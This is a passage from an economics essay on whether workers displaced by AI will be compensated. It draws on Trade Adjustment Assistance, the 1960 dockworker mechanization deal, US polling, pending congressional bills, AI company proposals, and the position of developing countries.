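Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to compensate workers displaced by trade, at a time when it was also lowering trade barriers. According to WITA's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2024), policymakers believed that offsetting individual losses would make it easier to expand trade. Workers could petition the Labor Department, but they qualified only if an investigator found that they had lost their jobs to imports or offshoring, so the program excluded workers displaced by machines.

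Those who did could receive retraining, a longer period of income support and help with health insurance. The Century Foundation put average training spending at $13,623 per participant, compared with $2,861 in the main federal program for other displaced workers. But few people took part. In the program's last years, the Labor Department approved roughly 100,000 workers a year, and many of them never enrolled. In 2007 the program paid out about $2 per US resident.

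Trade Adjustment Assistance seems to have worked fairly well for the workers it reached, though economists took a long time to establish this. A 2012 Mathematica evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers four years after losing their jobs, but participants may have had worse prospects to begin with. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, addressed this problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Petitions were assigned almost at random, so the comparison isolates the program's effect. Approved workers earned a total of close to $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end of that period they were no longer earning more per year.

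The program also included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. If their new job paid less than the old one, and no more than $50,000, the government paid half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker in the running example would lose $40,000 over those two years, so the insurance would replace a quarter of that loss and pay nothing afterward.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned more in the long run, mainly because they went back to work sooner. They also claimed fewer other benefits and paid more tax. The government saved money overall, according to a summary by Hyman and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

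Robert Shimer worries that compensation would discourage people from working. Wage insurance can instead encourage work because it pays only those who take a job, and in this case the cost of the transfer was apparently negative. The evidence comes from people around 50 who had lost jobs to trade while other employers were hiring. Wage insurance would do little for people who cannot find any job.

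Congress let the program lapse in 2022. Since July of that year, the Labor Department has not been able to approve new groups of workers.

Trade is an imperfect guide to automation. Chinese competition closed whole factories in particular towns, while Dutch workers left automating firms gradually and across many industries, which makes it easier to find another job. When a firm automates, its output and profits can stay in the country, where the government can tax them. Both differences should make workers displaced by automation easier to compensate than those displaced by imports, but the politics may be harder. Governments negotiate trade agreements, so opponents can bargain over the vote to approve them, whereas a firm can usually buy a machine or an AI system without anyone's approval.

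### The dockworkers who were paid

Dockworkers on the US West Coast are the best-known exception. Before 1960, their union, the ILWU, had rules that limited the weight of each load, set a minimum number of workers per gang and required some cargo to be handled more than once. The employers wanted to remove these rules and bring in machinery.

The two sides settled in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). The union gave up the restrictions on loads, gang sizes and repeated handling. The agreement let employers change work methods and "utilize labor-saving devices" as long as they observed the safety provisions. In return, the employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million from an earlier interim deal. A dockworker who retired at 65 after 25 years received $7,920, more than a year's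 basic pay. Others could retire early on a monthly payment. The employers also promised not to lay off fully registered workers because of the new methods, and the fund guaranteed these workers a minimum weekly income.

This payment was tied to the change, and the employers seem to have thought it good value, since they renewed the agreement in 1966 with larger retirement payments. But the fund did not pay everyone who stood to lose. It excluded partly registered workers, known as B men, and the casual workers below them, and it did nothing for people the ports would otherwise have hired later. Most of the money went to men who kept their jobs until they retired.

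Growing cargo also helped, because it meant the income guarantee was hardly tested. As shipping containers spread, dockworkers again worried about losing work, and a 134-day strike in 1971–72 led to a new weekly pay guarantee. The guarantee now covers up to 40 hours a week, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025), which puts the cost of benefits at $106,730 per registered worker. The association represents the employers and has an interest in making dockworkers look well paid. Still, it dates major improvements in their pension to a 2002 agreement on technology, which suggests that the union has continued to accept new technology in exchange for better benefits.

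Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have insisted on more control over the machines themselves. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises basic pay by 62%, bars fully automated equipment, and allows some semi-automated equipment with job guarantees. It also gives the union container royalties, a charge on containerized cargo that dates from 1960 and compensates dockworkers for the work they lost to containers.

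Few workers have that much leverage over AI. In its *Workers First Initiative on AI* of October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, called for stronger collective bargaining rights, training, and a role for workers in developing the technology. Unions would expect to win a share of the gains through collective bargaining, but only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union.

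Unlike the weavers and American factory workers, the West Coast dockworkers had the power to withhold something employers needed. Their contract let them block the new methods, and a strike could close every port on the coast. It also helped that a register listed who was entitled to money and that one association could collect it from all the employers. The weavers had no such power over the mills, and the law forbade them to form a union until 1824. Trade Adjustment Assistance began as part of a political bargain over tariffs, but its recipients had no way to enforce that bargain once Congress lost interest. Casual workers on the docks, who also had nothing to withhold, were left out.

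## Will governments and companies pay this time?

Most workers whose jobs AI threatens lack the bargaining power of the West Coast dockworkers, who could close ports, so the case for expecting compensation rests mainly on politics. The argument is that voters will demand help for displaced workers and politicians will provide it. AI companies would accept the cost because they can afford it and want to avoid a backlash, and governments would keep paying even if they came to need very few workers. Another part of the argument is that the winners and losers live under the same government, which can tax the winners to pay the losers. The argument is strongest on what voters want and weakest for workers in countries that own little AI.

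### What voters want

About eight in ten American adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, think it is extremely or very important for the government to protect workers as AI develops, according to an AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But people can call a goal important without being willing to pay for it.

Polls that name a policy are more useful. Blue Rose Research, which also tests campaign messages for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people online in March for *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). It asked which approach the government should prioritize to protect Americans from AI job losses, and 54% chose creating good-paying jobs for the workers affected. Another 17% chose giving people money directly, and 15% wanted the government to stay out of it.

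The firm also asked how people would prefer to pay for a program to protect workers. "A tax specifically on companies that profit the most from AI" got 49%, and a tax on people with more than $50 million got 27%. Respondents could not choose a tax they would pay themselves.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults about legislation that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The firm told a randomly chosen group of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it, but among Republicans it fell from 59% to 48%. The lower figures are probably a better guide to support in a real campaign, because voters would know who proposed it.

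Taxes also tend to be less popular than training. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey by an advocacy group that works with Blue Rose. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy and then had to choose a side. Of 79 policies, 61 had more supporters than opponents, and job and training programs were clearly more popular than taxes, income support or public ownership. The ranking was similar in a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters, reported in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Free training for displaced workers had 84% support. A tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, to fund payments to the unemployed, had the least support, at 69%.

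Even 69% support in a poll doesn't guarantee that a tax would win a majority in a vote. A month before Washington State voted on a carbon fee in 2018, the fee led by 50% to 36% in a Crosscut/Elway poll. Oil companies spent about $30 million against it, and 57% of voters rejected it. AI companies could afford to spend much more. People may also support a policy without choosing candidates based on it. AI came 29th in Blue Rose's ranking of 39 issues by importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year.

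### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced bills on AI's effects on workers without waiting for mass unemployment. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six such bills in the year to March 2026. The more expensive proposals mostly came later. The table compares four of them with two bipartisan measures.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives | Status |
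|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Jacobs and Foushee (Democrats) | AI companies: 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, whichever is more | Applies at once; rates rise with unemployment above 5% | State and local governments, nonprofits, unions and others that create jobs | Introduced August 2026 |
| Kelly (Democrat) | Largest technology companies, through taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Losing a job, for the unemployment benefits | Unemployed workers, who would get at least 75% of their wages for 26 weeks; job programs | Introduced September 2026, no co-sponsors |
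| Wyden (Democrat) | Data center operators, under a companion bill | Losing a job; benefits last 52 weeks if unemployment reaches 8.5% | Unemployed workers, including gig workers | Draft released October 2026, three co-sponsors |
| Sanders (independent) | AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, once, in shares | Nothing; payments are annual | Everyone, through dividends and public services | Released June 2026, no co-sponsors by September |
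| Gottheimer (Democrat) and Lawler (Republican) | Taxpayers in general | An employer pays for AI training | Employers, who get back 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year | Proposed |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (two senators from each party) | Taxpayers in general | Nothing | Nobody directly; it would track AI layoffs and study retraining | Introduced |

The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for compensation because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected very rapid AI progress to push many adults out of the labor force. If it did, the unemployment rate could stay low, which would keep the House Democrats' tax low too. The national rate has reached Wyden's threshold of 8.5% in only four downturns since 1948, and a slow loss of office jobs might never push it that high.

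The money would also miss many of the people who lost most. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) proposes grants for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. That is close to what voters told Blue Rose they wanted, but the outline gives displaced workers no priority for the new jobs. Under Kelly's bill, as described in Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), a worker who had earned $60,000 a year would get $22,500 over 26 weeks. If the worker then took a job at $40,000, the benefits would stop, even though they would still be earning $20,000 a year less than before.

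Wyden's draft contains the payment most closely tied to AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a Transition Wages program for people displaced by AI who return to education or training. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that they could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support. Someone would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss, much as Trade Adjustment Assistance investigators had to decide whether imports did.

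The taxes look small next to the possible losses. A 3% tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, enough to replace $20,000 a year in lost pay for 150,000 workers. Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would have to repay. His office gave Roll Call no estimate of how much the taxes would raise.

Sanders's fund would be far larger. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports his estimate that it would initially pay about $1,000 per person a year. For about 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion, more than half of the dividends S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Even if they were, $1,000 would replace only a twentieth of a $20,000 loss.

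None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, so they will chair the committees and can hold hearings. But Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans on electricity prices, independent testing and companies' liability for harm. It describes no plan to pay displaced workers, although Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, co-sponsors Wyden's bill.

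President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, as the policy analyst Ed Mills suggested to Reuters, but Trump would still have to sign it. The bipartisan bills are easier to pass because they put no obligations on AI companies, but for the same reason they offer displaced workers little. Trump has, however, said that "pieces could be given to the American public", meaning stakes in AI companies, so a public dividend may have a better chance during his term than a tax that pays for unemployment benefits.

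A crisis could change the politics quickly. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Trump signed a law that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to gig workers. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020), in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, calculated that more than two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. The United States can evidently pay generous compensation when Congress chooses to. But the government borrowed the money instead of taxing those who had gained, the supplement ended after four months, and the unemployed clearly weren't to blame for losing their jobs. AI displacement would resemble 2020 only if it were very sudden. If it happens one firm at a time, as it did in the Netherlands, Congress may never feel it has to act.

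### What the AI companies have offered

The leaders of AI companies have been fairly open to redistribution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a 2025 interview with Axios that about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model might go to the government, which would redistribute it. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that if AI permanently reduces demand for labor, many people will probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains.

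Sam Altman of OpenAI went further in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. He proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens, along with a tax on privately held land. OpenAI's 2026 plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, also includes a public wealth fund. But *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the version under discussion with the Trump administration is voluntary. Companies would donate shares, and industry sources guessed the stake would be 1% to 5%. Altman's original tax would have reached 5% in two years and continued to add 2.5% each year after that.

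OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion when Nolan wrote. A stake of 1% to 5% would be worth $8.5 billion to $42.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $25 to $125 per American. Nolan points out that giving away a small stake before selling shares to the public costs OpenAI relatively little and buys political goodwill. Anthropic was reportedly not discussing a stake with the administration.

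These suggestions to governments don't oblige the companies to pay anything if governments do nothing. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes or public-ownership plans before Congress, neither responded. OpenAI does have one formal arrangement for sharing its gains. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose mission is to benefit humanity, received about 26% of the company in a 2025 restructuring. But its initial $25 billion pledge was for health research and protection against AI risks, and displaced workers have no claim on it.

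The companies may still be sincere. A company that paid a token tax voluntarily would lose business to rivals that didn't, so it makes sense to ask for a law that binds everyone. Supporting a specific bill that sets a tax rate would be much better evidence of sincerity. Sanders told Roll Call that talks with AI executives are difficult because their companies can spend heavily against politicians who oppose them.

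The winners also include employers that automate and their customers, not only AI companies. In the running example, a 3% tax on the machine supplier's revenue would cover less than a twentieth of the workers' loss and leave the employer's gain untaxed. Fully compensating displaced workers would probably require broader taxes, such as a consumption tax, but the polls on who should pay did not include such taxes among the options.

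*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a mostly sympathetic essay, warns that public ownership of AI companies would tie the public interest to their profits and valuations. Sanders wants the fund's board to be able to block decisions that would destroy many jobs, but blocking profitable ones would reduce everyone's dividend.

### If governments no longer need workers

Even if Congress passes a generous program, a later Congress could cut it, and some writers argue that it would have less and less reason to keep it. Governments have depended on workers to pay taxes, staff the economy and fight wars, and workers could strike. If AI does most of the work, governments would need workers less and strikes would have less effect.

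In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because they faced a threat of revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but everyone knew that the payments might stop once the danger had passed. In their account, extending the vote made the promise of redistribution credible because poorer people could then vote for it themselves.

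Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply a similar logic to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-funded governments to neglect their people because their revenue doesn't depend on citizens being healthy and educated. Drago and Laine expect a government funded by AI revenue to have the same incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond money. States also need people to serve as officials, soldiers and police, and those people can refuse orders. If AI takes over these roles too, protest loses much of its force. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each replacement can look like an ordinary efficiency improvement.

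Citizens could still vote for compensation. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory partly supports relying on the vote, because it holds that extending the franchise was meant to make redistribution outlast the threat that produced it. US Social Security pays out about $1.5 trillion a year, mostly to retired people, who can't strike but do vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. But pensioners can also argue that they paid into the system during their careers and that younger workers expect to retire on it, and people who had never had a job could make neither argument.

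Norway and Alaska show that governments can share income that doesn't come from work. Norway invests its oil revenue in a national fund and generally spends about 3% of the fund's value each year through its public budget. But Norway had been a democracy with universal suffrage for more than half a century before it found oil, and most Norwegians work and pay taxes, so the government still needs them.

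Alaska is closer to what Altman and Sanders propose, because its Permanent Fund has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. Voters have kept the dividend even though the state has no income tax, but they have not been able to protect its size. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the dividend depends on an annual appropriation. Nolan adds that a national fund holding shares in unprofitable AI companies would be much harder to run than one built on oil.

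All of these examples come from places where most people's work is still valuable, so they don't show what would happen if it weren't. Voting probably protects redistribution for a long time where elections are secure. The lost-leverage argument hardly applies to the next few years, when most voters will still have jobs, but it does suggest acting early, because if workers lose bargaining power as AI improves, they will get better terms now than later. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take back than a benefit that a legislature must renew every year.

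### Workers whose jobs go to AI owned abroad

Even a government that wants to compensate its workers needs something to tax. Nearly two million people in the Philippines work in call centers and other outsourced services, many of them for American companies. If those companies replace them with AI run from the United States, the gains would go to American firms and their customers. The US government could tax those gains, but the people who lost their jobs don't vote there. They would look to the Philippine government for help, and it would have less tax revenue than before.

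In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could reverse some of the progress developing countries have made over the past half century. Many poor countries grew by selling goods and services made with cheap labor. If machines can do the same work, the price of what these countries sell falls relative to what they buy, and a country can become poorer even as the world becomes richer. A few firms, mostly in rich countries, also tend to dominate AI industries. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend changes to international tax and intellectual property rules, as well as policies that developing countries can adopt themselves.

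*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, estimates that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Low-income countries have fewer office jobs that AI could do, so they may also lose fewer jobs directly. People there could gain a lot from cheap medical advice or tutoring, but these benefits, like cheaper goods, would do little for a call center worker who loses a salary.

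Developing countries can tax AI services that foreign companies sell to their residents, and the Philippines began charging value-added tax on foreign digital services in 2025. These taxes raise no money for them when an American company uses an American AI system to answer American customers. An international agreement called Pillar One would have let countries tax more of the profits of large multinationals, but it has not taken effect, and the United States withdrew its support in 2025. The agreement would have given the new taxing rights mainly to the countries where customers live, so the Philippines would have gained little when the customers were American.

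The European Union has a cross-border scheme, the Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps member states pay for retraining and job-search support after large layoffs, including, since 2021, those caused by automation. It is small, and it exists because the members already share a budget and a parliament. No comparable fund covers both the countries that own most AI and the poorer countries whose workers it may displace. Foreign aid could serve the same purpose, but it is voluntary, and donor countries have been cutting it.
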